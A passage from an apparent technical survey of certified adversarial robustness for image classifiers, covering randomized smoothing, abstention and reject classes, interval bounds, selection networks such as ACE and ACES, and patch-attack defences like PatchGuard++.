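| 100 | 51 | below 0.5 | none | ⊥ | ⊥ |
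| 100,000 | 51,000 | 0.505 | 0.006 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| 100 | 90 | 0.775 | 0.38 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| 100,000 | 90,300 | 0.90 | 0.64 | label | ⊥ |

CERTIFY itself abstains if the top label gets 51 of 100 votes, because a label whose true probability is below one half could easily get that many. If the label gets 51,000 of 100,000 votes, its true probability is almost certainly above one half, but the certified radius is nearly zero, so the final check withholds the answer.

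In the last row, the lower bound of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.64, so the model serves the answer if the required radius is 0.5 and withholds it if the required radius is 0.75. If the true share is 90.3%, even unlimited votes would certify a radius of only 0.65, because a radius of 0.75 requires a share of 93.3%. To reach 0.75, the developer would need a base classifier that handles noise better, or a different noise level. With only 100 votes, the same input fails even at 0.5, but only because the sample is too small.

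Reports of certified robustness must count both kinds of abstention as failures. *Robust Privacy* (2026) warns that leaving them out would overstate the guarantee.

Badly chosen noise can cause most abstentions. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares equal noise on every feature of the network traffic with noise matched to what an attacker can alter. On one dataset, a language model abstained on 68% of samples with equal noise and on 8% with matched noise. This gap in abstentions explains most of the 72-point difference in certified accuracy. Equal noise also disturbs features that help the model recognise attacks, such as the server's timing. On another dataset, certified accuracy was low because the smoothed classifier was right only 30–42% of the time, rather than because of abstentions.

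### What a failure probability of 0.1% means

At $\alpha = 0.001$, each call to CERTIFY has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying an input that isn't robust at the returned radius. This error comes from the random noise, which is redrawn on every call, so an attacker can resubmit the same image until a draw produces a false certificate. Over 10,000 queries, an attacker could get up to 10 false certificates on average. Resubmitting an image doesn't help against a sound deterministic certifier.

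The chance that a served answer is robust can be lower than 99.9%. Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that a confidence interval gives no guarantee about an individual estimate once that estimate has been made. If all 10,000 queries use images that aren't robust at the required radius, the model will abstain on nearly all of them, but every answer it serves will have a false certificate.

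Ten is an upper limit, and the errors likely to occur are small. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a radius of 0.5 requires a true vote share of 84.1%. If the true share is 83%, a sample of 100,000 votes will practically never produce a lower bound that high. An attacker who knows the network can look for an image just below the threshold, where the failure rate approaches 0.1%. But the true vote share there still guarantees a radius of almost 0.5, so the certificate can be wrong only about changes between that radius and 0.5.

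Hu and colleagues argue that any such error rate makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute, and that reducing it takes many more noisy copies. They are right on the first point, because no finite sample brings the rate to zero. The second seems overstated, because lowering $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of unanimous votes needed for a given radius. The attacker's 10,000 queries would then produce at most 0.01 false certificates on average.

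### How the number of votes limits the radius

Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, a finite sample can't prove that the true share is 100%. After $n$ unanimous votes, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, so the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

For $\alpha = 0.001$, this limit is $1.50\sigma$ with 100 votes, $3.20\sigma$ with 10,000 and $3.81\sigma$ with 100,000. A million votes would raise it only to about $4.35\sigma$. More noise raises the limit but makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues report these certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, using 100,000 votes; the last column follows from the formula.

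| $\sigma$ | Accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 3.81 |

The zeros come from the limit on the radius, not from a sudden loss of robustness. At $\sigma = 0.25$, a quarter of the images still pass at a radius of 0.75, but none can pass at 1.0 with this number of votes.

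### The cost of each answer

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card. PREDICT with 100 votes took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image. It abstained on 12% of the images, compared with 4% for 1,000 votes and 1% for 10,000. Most of the extra abstentions replaced wrong answers. Going from 10,000 votes down to 100 reduced wrong answers from 30% to 23% of the images and correct answers from 69% to 65%.

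CERTIFY fixes the number of votes in advance. If the bound is just short of what is required after 100,000 votes, the operator can't simply draw more and test again, because the first test has used up the permitted failure probability. CERTIFY also draws all the votes even if the first ten show that an input has no chance of passing.

Voráček solves both problems with a confidence sequence, which updates the bounds as votes arrive and keeps them all valid simultaneously with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. One version uses imaginary bets on the votes. For each possible true share, it sets up a game whose odds would be fair if that share were correct, and bets on each vote based on the earlier ones. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, so the procedure discards as implausible any share at which the bets win that much. Sampling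 stops when the remaining shares are either all above or all below the share needed for the required radius.

On CIFAR-10, this approach needed an average of 531 votes to decide whether an image was certifiable at radius 0.5, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. At radius 2, the averages were 2,130 and 4,623. The approach suits the certify-or-abstain rule, which requires only a yes or no at one radius.

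Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, run the network once instead of many times. They use a linear approximation to estimate how noise would affect its scores, then draw the votes from the resulting distribution. On small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, this was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing. Lin and colleagues say the method preserves the formal guarantee, but the binomial bound covers only the sampling error from drawing votes from the approximate distribution. If the approximation overstates the true vote share, the certified radius can be too large, however many votes one draws.

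### Results on ImageNet

In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence known to work on full-size ImageNet images. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 sampled test images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0. The network used for radius 0.5 was 67% accurate on clean images, so under the certify-or-abstain rule it would withhold correct answers on about 18% of them.

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network trained only on clean images usually gives unstable labels under heavy noise. Cohen and colleagues therefore added noise to the training images. Salman and colleagues first altered the training images to fool the smoothed classifier, then added noise. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet to 56% at radius 0.5 and 45% at radius 1.0.

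These older results remain strong compared with deterministic certificates such as LipNeXt's, which need no sampling. At radius 1 on ImageNet, Salman and colleagues certified about twice as many images as LipNeXt. On CIFAR-10, they certified 63% of images at radius 0.5 with extra training data, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the smaller radius of about 0.42.

### Removing the noise before classifying

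Denoised smoothing works with a classifier that was not trained on noisy images. A second network removes the noise from each noisy copy of the image before the classifier labels it. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and the classifier together form the theorem's base classifier. The theorem also applies to systems that combine several classifiers, such as those in *Robust and Accurate* (2022).

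Since 2022, researchers have used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, as ready-made denoisers. They choose the diffusion step whose noise level matches $\sigma$ and remove all the noise at once, which is faster than denoising step by step and avoids accumulating errors.

The cleaned images still differ from real ones. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, measured the difference on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that it grows with $\sigma$. It arises because the diffusion model's estimate of the noise is inaccurate. They search for noise that leads to cleaned images the classifier mislabels, then train the classifier on those images. They report the best certified accuracy so far for $\ell_2$ changes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their method is less convenient than the original because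 the classifier needs further training.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that on ImageNet, extra denoising steps add randomness and lower clean accuracy. Taking five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy further. On easy images, the additional votes increase the correct label's share, which increases the certified radius.

### Smoothing with an explicit reject option

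Some versions build the required radius into the classifier. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a 2021 method for segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of an image. The developer chooses a threshold $\tau$ of at least one half. The smoothed model labels a pixel if the leading label's share exceeds $\tau$ and abstains on that pixel otherwise. Every labelled pixel then has a certified radius of at least $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a threshold of 0.9 amounts to requiring a radius of 0.64.

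A filter can also reject individual noisy copies before the vote. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), the certifier counts the rejected copies separately and abstains unless the lower bound on the leading label's share is higher than the upper bound on the runner-up's share.

Suppose the filter rejects 50% of the copies, 40% vote for $A$, and 10% vote for $B$. CERTIFY would abstain because fewer than half of the copies vote for $A$. But the proof of the radius formula compares $A$ with one rival at a time, so the rejected copies don't have to count as votes for $B$. Ignoring sampling error, shares of 40% and 10% give a radius of about 0.26 when $\sigma = 0.5$.

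## Training a reject output and certifying the choice to abstain

Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network to abstain under attack, but such training gives no guarantee against untried attacks. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, trained a similar reject class and proved, for individual test images, that no attack within a given radius can produce a wrong label. Their certifier counts an abstention on an altered image as a success, so it can certify an image even if the network doesn't give the correct label everywhere within that radius.

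### A certificate that accepts two outputs

The network has a score for each class and one more, $f_\bot$, for abstaining. In a GloRo Net the ⊥ score follows from the other scores and the Lipschitz bounds, but here the network learns it like any other score. The output is whichever option scores highest. Let $y$ be the true label of a clean image $x$. For every wrong class $k$, the certificate requires

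$$\min_{x' \in U(x)} \max\big( f_y(x') - f_k(x'),\; f_\bot(x') - f_k(x') \big) > 0.$$

If this holds, either the true class $y$ or ⊥ scores higher than $k$ at every point in $U(x)$. If it holds for every wrong class, an attacker limited to $U(x)$ can obtain only $y$ or an abstention. Ordinary certification requires $y$ itself to score higher than $k$ throughout $U(x)$, whereas here $y$ can do so close to the clean image and ⊥ can do so further out.

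The condition doesn't require the network to answer the clean image, so a network that always abstains would satisfy it on every image. Tramèr's robust accuracy with detection excludes such networks, because it also requires a correct answer on the clean image.

### Checking the condition with interval bounds

Sheikholeslami and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius $r$, each pixel value starts with an interval that extends $r$ to either side of its clean value. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $h$, a layer with matrix $W$ and bias $b$ turns them into

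$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad h' = |W|\,h,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix with all its minus signs removed. ReLU then replaces any negative end of an interval with zero. For example, suppose a unit doubles one input, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and subtracts three times another, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The midpoint of the result is 0.4 and the half-width is 0.5, so the unit's value is between −0.1 and 0.9 before ReLU and between 0 and 0.9 after it.

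The whole computation takes about as much compute as running the network twice. The intervals are valid but often too wide, because the method ignores dependencies between units. For example, if two units are always equal and range from 0 to 1, their difference is always 0, but the method gives it an interval from −1 to 1. The excess width builds up from layer to layer.

The last step has to deal with the maximum in the condition. It would be enough to show that $y$ beats $k$ throughout the ball, or that ⊥ does, but often neither is true. Suppose the last hidden layer has a single unit whose value $z$ lies between 0 and 1, and the two leads over class $k$ are

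$$f_y - f_k = 1 - 2z, \qquad f_\bot - f_k = 2z - 0.5.$$

The true class scores below $k$ when $z = 1$, and ⊥ scores below $k$ when $z = 0$. But their leads over $k$ average 0.25 for every $z$, so at least one lead is always 0.25 or more, and $k$ can't have the highest score.

The general check uses a weighted average. For any weight $\eta$ between 0 and 1,

$$\max(A, B) \ge \eta A + (1 - \eta) B.$$

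With $A$ and $B$ as the two leads, the right side is a linear function of the values in the last hidden layer. One can minimize it by setting each value separately to whichever end of its interval makes the result smaller. If the minimum is above zero for some weight $\eta$, the condition holds for class $k$. The best $\eta$ can differ from one wrong class to another. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023), the 2021 method finds the best $\eta$ exactly by sorting a list of values computed from the last two layers. With the best $\eta$, the looseness comes entirely from the intervals, not from this step.

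### The training loss

As with Lipschitz bounds, the developer has to train the network so that its bounds are tight enough to be useful. The loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{robust}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{robust or abstain}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{clean}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the worst image in each ball, and the last is the same loss on clean images. In both, abstaining counts as a mistake. The middle term also uses the worst image in each ball, but takes the smaller of two losses, one for the true label and one for ⊥.

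Suppose the network gives an attacked image a 5% probability of the true label and a 90% probability of ⊥. The usual logarithmic loss is then 3.0 for the true label and 0.1 for ⊥. For this image, the first part of the training loss is 3.0, but the middle part is only 0.1. A larger $\lambda_1$ therefore makes the network more likely to abstain under attack. Finding the worst image exactly is too hard, so training replaces the first two parts with upper bounds computed from the intervals.

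Sheikholeslami and colleagues report that the method does better than interval bound propagation without a reject class, especially at large radii. On CIFAR-10, at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, their provable robust error was 63.63% and their error on clean images was 55.6%. At 16/255, the provable robust error was 67.92% and the clean error was 66.37%. The gap is small at the larger radius only because the network already fails on two-thirds of the clean images.

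### Several reject classes

The altered versions of an image can differ greatly, and a single learned score may not be high on all of them. Baharlouei and colleagues therefore give the network $M$ reject classes and count the output as an abstention if any of them scores highest. The condition takes the maximum over $M + 1$ leads instead of two, and the check uses $M + 1$ weights that add up to 1. Sorting no longer finds the best weights, so the method improves them step by step, with computation that grows in proportion to $M$. It can stop early because any weights that give a minimum above zero are enough for a proof.

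Adding a layer that takes the maximum of the $M$ reject scores would produce a single reject score and leave the outputs identical, but the extra layer makes the intervals looser. In a toy problem with 400 points, interval bounds verified 14 points with the help of two reject classes and failed on 13. With a single reject class and one more layer, they verified 8 points with its help and failed on 21.

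On CIFAR-10, small networks with one convolutional layer did better as the number of reject classes rose from one to four, then got worse. With ten, they did worse than with one. Several of the reject classes had come to catch the same adversarial images, a problem Baharlouei and colleagues call model degeneracy.

Their remedy uses the weights from the check. If a reject class gets almost no weight on average, it contributes almost nothing to the proofs. For a batch of training images, let $\bar\eta_m$ be the average weight of reject class $m$ and let $t$ be a small threshold. The penalty is

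$$\mu \sum_{m} \max(0,\; t - \bar\eta_m)^2,$$

where $\mu$ sets its strength. The penalty is zero once every class has an average weight of at least $t$. With it, performance stayed almost constant from four reject classes to ten. Baharlouei and colleagues therefore suggest using as many reject classes as there are labels, so that the developer needn't search for the best number. Without the penalty, the best numbers were four for CIFAR-10 and three for MNIST.

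They report that using several reject classes instead of one raises verified accuracy by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and more than 2% on MNIST. Any such figure also depends on the certifier. When they checked the same CIFAR-10 networks with β-CROWN, a slower method that splits hard cases into smaller ones, verified accuracy rose by another 1% to 2%.

The benefit of several reject classes is harder to see in the test with a PGD attack on MNIST, where each pixel could change by up to 0.4 of the full range. The attack succeeded on 4.15% of images with one reject class and 3.91% with several, but the clean error rose from 4.74% to 4.97%, about as much as the attack success rate fell. Training with interval bounds and no reject class gave a clean error of 2.27% and an attack success rate of 6.68%, so most of the change came from adding the first reject class.

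### No proof for the answer a user receives

Computing the certificate for a reject class requires a clean image and its true label, which a deployed system doesn't have. The system runs the network once on the image it receives and returns a label or an abstention, without a proof for that image.

Suppose an attacker starts from a clean image that would have failed the check and finds an altered version that the network labels wrongly. The user sees an answer that looks just like one for an image that would have passed the check.

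A developer could run a similar check on each received image $x'$, with the predicted label $j$ in place of $y$. If it passed, the network would return $j$ or ⊥ at every point within $r$ of $x'$, including the clean image. This would rule out a switch from one label to another, but it is a weaker guarantee than the certify-or-abstain rule gives, because the attacker may have turned an abstention into an answer. Running this check also requires a certifier when the system runs, and avoiding that is the main practical advantage of a learned reject class.

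### How much a reject option can gain

Tramèr shows that, if we ignore computing time, letting a model detect altered images instead of labelling them correctly at most doubles the attacker's radius it can withstand.

He asks the reader to compare two imaginary claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier that never abstains is correct on 90% of images under any $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 4/255. The best comparable result when he wrote was about 79%, so most researchers would doubt this claim. The second is that a model that may abstain has a robust accuracy with detection of 90% at 8/255. This claim is harder to judge, because detectors had no established benchmark. But anyone who accepts the second claim has to accept the first, if computing time is ignored.

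The proof builds a classifier $H$ out of the selective classifier $G$. Let $r$ be the radius at which $G$ is robust with detection. Given a received input $x'$, the classifier $H$ works as follows:

1. Run $G$ on $x'$. If it answers, return that label.
2. If it abstains, search for a point within $r/2$ of $x'$ that $G$ does answer, and return the label of that point.
3. If there is no such point, return a random label.

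Suppose $G$ is robust with detection at radius $r$ on a clean input $x$ with true label $y$, and an attacker moves $x$ by at most $r/2$, to $x'$. If $G$ answers $x'$, the answer must be $y$, because $x'$ is within $r$ of $x$. If $G$ abstains, the search will find a point that $G$ answers, because $x$ itself is within $r/2$ of $x'$ and $G$ answers it. Any point the search finds is within $r/2$ of $x'$, and so within $r$ of $x$, which means that $G$'s answer there is also $y$. So $H$ returns $y$ for every attack within $r/2$, and its robust accuracy at $r/2$ is at least as high as $G$'s robust accuracy with detection at $r$. Its clean accuracy is also at least as high as $G$'s, because $H$ repeats every answer that $G$ gives.

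The earlier number-line model can serve as $G$. It answers "positive" above 1 and "negative" below −1, and abstains in between. For the clean input 1.5 and a budget of 2.4, the attacker can get no lower than −0.9, where $G$ abstains. With half that budget, he can reach 0.3, where $G$ also abstains. $H$ then searches from −0.9 to 1.5. In that range, $G$ answers only above 1, so $H$ returns "positive".

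Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver expects 000 or 111. Flipping one or two bits can't turn one into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

The converse follows from the midpoint argument. The certify-or-abstain rule, with a perfect certifier, turns a classifier that is robust at $r/2$ into a model that is robust with detection at $r$. Tramèr states this for any metric, but his proof assumes that midpoints exist, which isn't true under every metric. This construction reduces clean accuracy to the robust accuracy of the original classifier, whereas going from $G$ to $H$ preserves it.

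### Why an impractical classifier matters

For a neural network, step 2 of the construction is an intractable search, so $H$ is impractical to deploy. Tramèr uses it instead to judge whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. Since $H$ needs no training data beyond what $G$ used, a very robust detector could be turned into a very robust classifier without more data, with extra computation only at inference.

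Tramèr concedes that unlimited computing time might make such a classifier possible, but he thinks robust classification is limited by a lack of data, not computing power. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but it does much worse on new ones. For one artificial problem, theorists have proved that robust classification needs more data however much computing power is available. Tramèr's argument is therefore partly a proof and partly a judgement about what makes robust classification difficult.

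Some limits on classifiers therefore also apply to detectors. For certain tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy provably has low robust accuracy at some radius. The reduction implies a similar limit for detectors at twice that radius. (Tramèr's text gives half the radius, but his theorem supports only the doubled one.) Results that show only that finding a robust classifier takes too much computation don't apply to detectors, because $H$ is allowed unlimited computation.

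### What 14 published detectors implied

Tramèr applied the test to 14 detectors from the literature, none of them certified. Where a paper gave no robust accuracy with detection, he derived a lower bound from its error rates. One CIFAR-10 detector, for example, had a reported clean error of 5%, rejected up to 20% of clean images and missed up to 19% of attacked ones. Even if these errors never fell on the same image, 56% of images would remain, so the claim amounts to a robust accuracy with detection of at least 56% at the claimed $\ell_2$ radius of 4.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached only 10% robust accuracy at radius 2.0.

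Twelve of the 14 claims implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. A 2019 detector's claimed robust accuracy of 75% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 2.9 implied a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best result was 30%. Another paper claimed at least 74% on MNIST at an $\ell_2$ radius of 8.9. That radius is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another.

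The gaps vary a lot. One ImageNet detector scored 7% against the best classifier's 5%, and one MNIST detector scored 98% against 94%. Gaps this small hardly justify rejecting a claim outright. Tramèr also treats results against a fixed set of attacks as claims about the worst case. The measurements may have been accurate, but most of the papers did not test attacks designed around the detector, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors with stronger attacks. The two detectors that passed Tramèr's test scored below the best classifier, at 66% against 79% and 30% against 55%, which shows only that their claims aren't surprising.

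### The comparison for certified models

Certified figures don't have this problem, since a proof covers every attack. Tramèr set the results of Sheikholeslami and colleagues beside those of the best certified classifier he knew of, which dates from 2020 and never abstains. The figures are for CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ changes:

| Radius with a reject class | Certified robust accuracy with detection | Radius without a reject class | Certified robust accuracy |
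|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

The first figure is slightly too high, since an error of 63.63% would leave 36.4%. The comparison also assumes that the network answers correctly on the clean version of every image counted as verified, which the certificate's condition alone doesn't ensure.

In each row, the reject class covers twice the radius at nearly the same accuracy. When both models are compared at the same radius, 8/255, 37% of images are safe with a reject class and 33% without one. This four-point gain is small, especially since "safe" with a reject class may mean only that the model abstains.

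Tramèr sees the match as support for his view that, with current techniques, certified detection at a given radius is about as hard as certified classification at half that radius. But he also says that the reduction is less meaningful for certified models than for the 14 detectors. With unlimited time, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every point in the ball, so an inefficient classifier with much higher certified accuracy than the best practical one would not be surprising. The "teacher" network of Melis and colleagues, for example, did well under attack, but the certifier could prove almost none of its answers robust in the time allowed. If a certified detector did far better than the table suggests, the improvement might come only from a faster way to prove existing robustness.

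The 2026 "student" network of Melis and colleagues has no reject class, but under the certify-or-abstain rule its certified accuracy of 35.84% at 8/255 is also a lower bound on its robust accuracy with detection at 16/255. That is higher than the 32% that the learned reject class achieved in 2021, and each answer comes with a guarantee. However, the complete certifier that Melis and colleagues used is slow and would have to run on every image, while a network with a reject class needs a single pass.

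### Passing the input to another network

Instead of abstaining, a system can hand difficult inputs to a second network. Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, call their version ACE. It has three parts. A certified network $C$ is easy to verify but not very accurate, a core network $D$ is accurate but has no certificate, and a gate $S$ outputs 1 or 0 to choose between them:

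$$F_{\text{ACE}}(x) = S(x)\, C(x) + (1 - S(x))\, D(x).$$

The gate can be a separate network, or it can use the entropy of the certified network's probabilities, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one class. An entropy gate selects $C$ when the entropy is below a threshold. On CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255, Müller and colleagues reached 90.1% clean accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy. The student network of Melis and colleagues has more than twice that certified accuracy at the same radius, but its clean accuracy is about 11 points lower.

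A certificate for $C$ alone does not protect the output of the whole system. Suppose the inputs are real numbers, $C$ outputs the sign of its input, and the gate sends numbers above 1 to $C$ and all others to $D$. The clean input 1.2 goes to $C$, which labels every positive number "positive", so its label is certified at radius 1. But an attacker can move the input to 0.9, which the gate sends to $D$. If $D$ labels 0.9 "negative", so does the system. The certificate for $C$ is still valid, but $C$ no longer supplies the answer. The certificate therefore protects the system's output only against changes smaller than 0.2, the distance from 1.2 to the gate's threshold.

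The gate therefore needs its own certificate. There are three ways to prove that the combined output stays the same throughout a ball:

| What the certifier can prove about the gate | What else it has to prove |
|---|---|
| It chooses $C$ at every point | $C$ gives one label throughout the ball |
| It chooses $D$ at every point | $D$ gives one label throughout the ball |
| Nothing | $C$ and $D$ both give the same single label throughout the ball |

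The last two require a proof about $D$. In the notes to *ACE*, eth-sri's public code for the method, the developers warn that certifying the core network is usually neither feasible nor successful, because it is large and was not trained for certification. They recommend switching that attempt off. So in practice, the system has a certificate only when both the gate and $C$ have one, and its certified radius is the smaller of the two.

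Unlike the certificate for a reject class, this one does not need the true label, so the system can compute it for each input it receives. Answers from the core network are not certified. An attacker who makes the certificate fail may get an answer from $D$, the network that is easier to fool, instead of an abstention. Users therefore have to know which answers are certified and what to do with the others.

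### ACES and the selection threshold

*Certify or Predict* relies on deterministic certifiers, which limits the size of $C$ and of the gate. The ACES method in *Robust and Accurate* replaces both with smoothed versions, each of which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. The core network receives only the original input and runs once, so it can be much larger with little extra computation.

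The procedure first computes a lower bound $\underline{p}_S$ on the vote share for the gate's leading choice and a lower bound $\underline{p}_C$ on the share for the leading label of $C$. Each bound may fail with probability at most $\alpha/2$, so the chance that either fails is at most $\alpha$. There are then four possible results:

1. The gate chooses $C$, and both bounds are above one half. The system returns the leading label of $C$ with the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\min(\underline{p}_S, \underline{p}_C)\big)$.
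2. The gate clearly chooses $D$. The system returns the label from $D$ with a radius of zero.
3. Neither of these applies, but $C$ has a clear majority for the same label that $D$ gives. The system returns this label, again with a radius of zero.
4. In all other cases, the system abstains.

With $\sigma = 0.5$, bounds of 0.95 for the label and 0.90 for the gate give radii of 0.82 and 0.64, so the combined output is certified at the smaller radius, 0.64. In the third case, the choice of network is uncertain but does not affect the answer. The procedure certifies no radius there because it does not prove how $D$ behaves nearby.

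ACES still abstains sometimes, but unlike a model with a reject class, it does so when it has too few votes to establish what the combined system would output. An input that merely lacks a certificate usually gets an answer.

The experiments used the entropy gate, which did better here than a separate selection network, although the separate network had been much the better one in the deterministic version. The entropy runs from 0 to 1, and the gate favours $C$ when it is at most $\theta$. At $\theta = 0$ the core network answers everything, and at $\theta = 1$ the smoothed network does. These results are for 500 ImageNet test images, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\ell_2$ radii:

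| $\theta$ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | Certified accuracy at radius 1 | Images for which the choice of $C$ is certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 32.6% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 41.2% | 35.8% | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 44.4% | 39.2% | 62.8% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold $\theta$ from 1 to 0.3 raises clean accuracy by 11.6 points and lowers certified accuracy at radius 1 by only 3 points, because the smoothed network could not have correctly certified most of the images that the gate passes on at this stage. Lowering it further to 0.1 raises clean accuracy by another 11.2 points but lowers certified accuracy by 11. The developer can choose the balance after training, because changing $\theta$ doesn't require new networks.

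At a threshold of $\theta = 0.1$, the system is right on 80.0% of clean images, but it is both right and certified at radius 1 on only 28.2%. On the other 51.8% of images, the system answers correctly if nobody has tampered with the image, but the user has no guarantee at that radius if somebody has.

If those answers are too risky to use, the developer can withhold every answer that isn't certified at radius 1, which turns ACES back into a certify-or-abstain system. At $\theta = 0.1$ it would answer at most 31.8% of clean images. Since 28.2% are certified and correct, at most 3.6% could get a certified wrong answer, so the selective risk would be at most about 11%. At $\theta = 0.2$ it would answer 35.8% of the images correctly, and by the same calculation its selective risk could be up to 25%. A certified gate can therefore also remove many robust but wrong answers.

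## Which input changes are covered: norm balls, patches and out-of-distribution inputs

Most of the certificates so far protect against an attacker who changes a whole image slightly. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign instead changes a small part of the image completely. Another attacker might submit a photograph of something outside the model's classes. Whether a certificate helps against these attacks depends on what it allows the attacker to do, what it guarantees about the output, and whether the proof concerns the received input or a clean test image.

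### How much fits inside a norm ball

An ImageNet image usually has 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values. An $\ell_2$ radius of 1 is large by the standards of published certificates. Within that radius, an attacker could shift every value by about two-thirds of one step of 1/255, or change one colour value of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum.

Many ordinary changes to an input are far larger than the usual norm balls allow. Brightening a photograph by a tenth of the full range moves every value by about 25 of the 255 steps, while the largest $\ell_\infty$ radius in common use on CIFAR-10 allows 8. Rotating an image slightly moves its edges, and where black meets white, a shift of one pixel changes some values by all 255 steps. Rewording a sentence has no radius until someone defines a distance between words. A certificate for any of these changes needs a perturbation set defined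 for that change, such as all rotations of up to five degrees.

Small changes to a whole image are also hard to make in the physical world. Huang, Ma and Li (2023) give four reasons in *PatchCensor*: a noisy environment can destroy the perturbation, the camera may not capture it, printers reproduce it badly, and the attacker usually can't alter the background. Norm balls are therefore a better model of an attacker who can edit the image file than of one who can only alter the object in front of the camera.

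### Patches

In a patch attack, the attacker chooses one region of the image and replaces everything in it. Let $P$ be a grid with 1 at every pixel inside the region and 0 elsewhere, let $\mathbb{P}$ be the set of regions he may choose, and let $\odot$ stand for multiplication pixel by pixel. The perturbation set is

$$U(x) = \{(1-P) \odot x + P \odot z \;:\; P \in \mathbb{P},\ z \text{ any image}\}.$$

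Most patch experiments allow one square of a fixed size, placed anywhere in the image. A common choice is 32 × 32 pixels on a 224 × 224 image, about 2% of the area. Turning such a square from black to white is an $\ell_2$ change of about 55, so an $\ell_2$ certificate of radius 1 does not cover it. Changing every pixel by one intensity level falls outside a patch certificate.

Because the patch can have any content, the same proof covers accidental changes if the affected area fits inside an allowed region. Huang and colleagues mention a partly blurred lens and an unexpected object in front of the camera.

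### PatchGuard++ step by step

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *PatchGuard++*, use a network in which each internal feature depends on only 33 × 33 pixels. A patch can affect only the features whose fields of view overlap it. These fit inside a square window on the feature map with a width of

$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil,$$

where $p$ is the width of the patch, $r$ the width of each field of view and $s$ the spacing between neighbouring fields. For a 32-pixel patch, 33-pixel fields and a spacing of 8 pixels, the window is 8 features wide.

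The model processes a received image as follows:

1. Classify the image normally, and call the label $j$.
2. Place the window at each position in turn, set the features inside it to zero, and classify what remains.
3. If any of these masked predictions has a label other than $j$ and a confidence above a threshold $\tau$, raise an alert.
4. Otherwise return $j$.

An alert counts as an abstention. To certify a clean test image with true label $y$, the developer applies the same masks and checks that every masked prediction is $y$ with confidence above $\tau$.

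Suppose a clean image passes this check and an attacker adds a patch. At some position, the window covers every feature that the patch can affect. The remaining features match those of the clean image, so the masked prediction at that position is still $y$ with a confidence above $\tau$. If the network gives the whole patched image any other label, the two predictions differ and step 3 raises an alert. The attacker can therefore obtain only $y$ or an alert. This holds whatever the patch contains, so it covers an attacker who knows the network and the defence. It depends on the patch's size, because a larger patch might affect features that no single window can cover.

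On ImageNet with 2% patches and $\tau = 0.5$, the model answered 60.9% of clean images correctly without an alert, and 39.0% passed the check. Raising $\tau$ to 0.8 changed these figures to 62.9% and 28.0%. With a higher threshold, the model ignores more of the masked predictions, so it raises fewer false alerts, but fewer images pass the check. On an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet, 92.9% passed at $\tau = 0.5$.

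### Answering only when all masks agree

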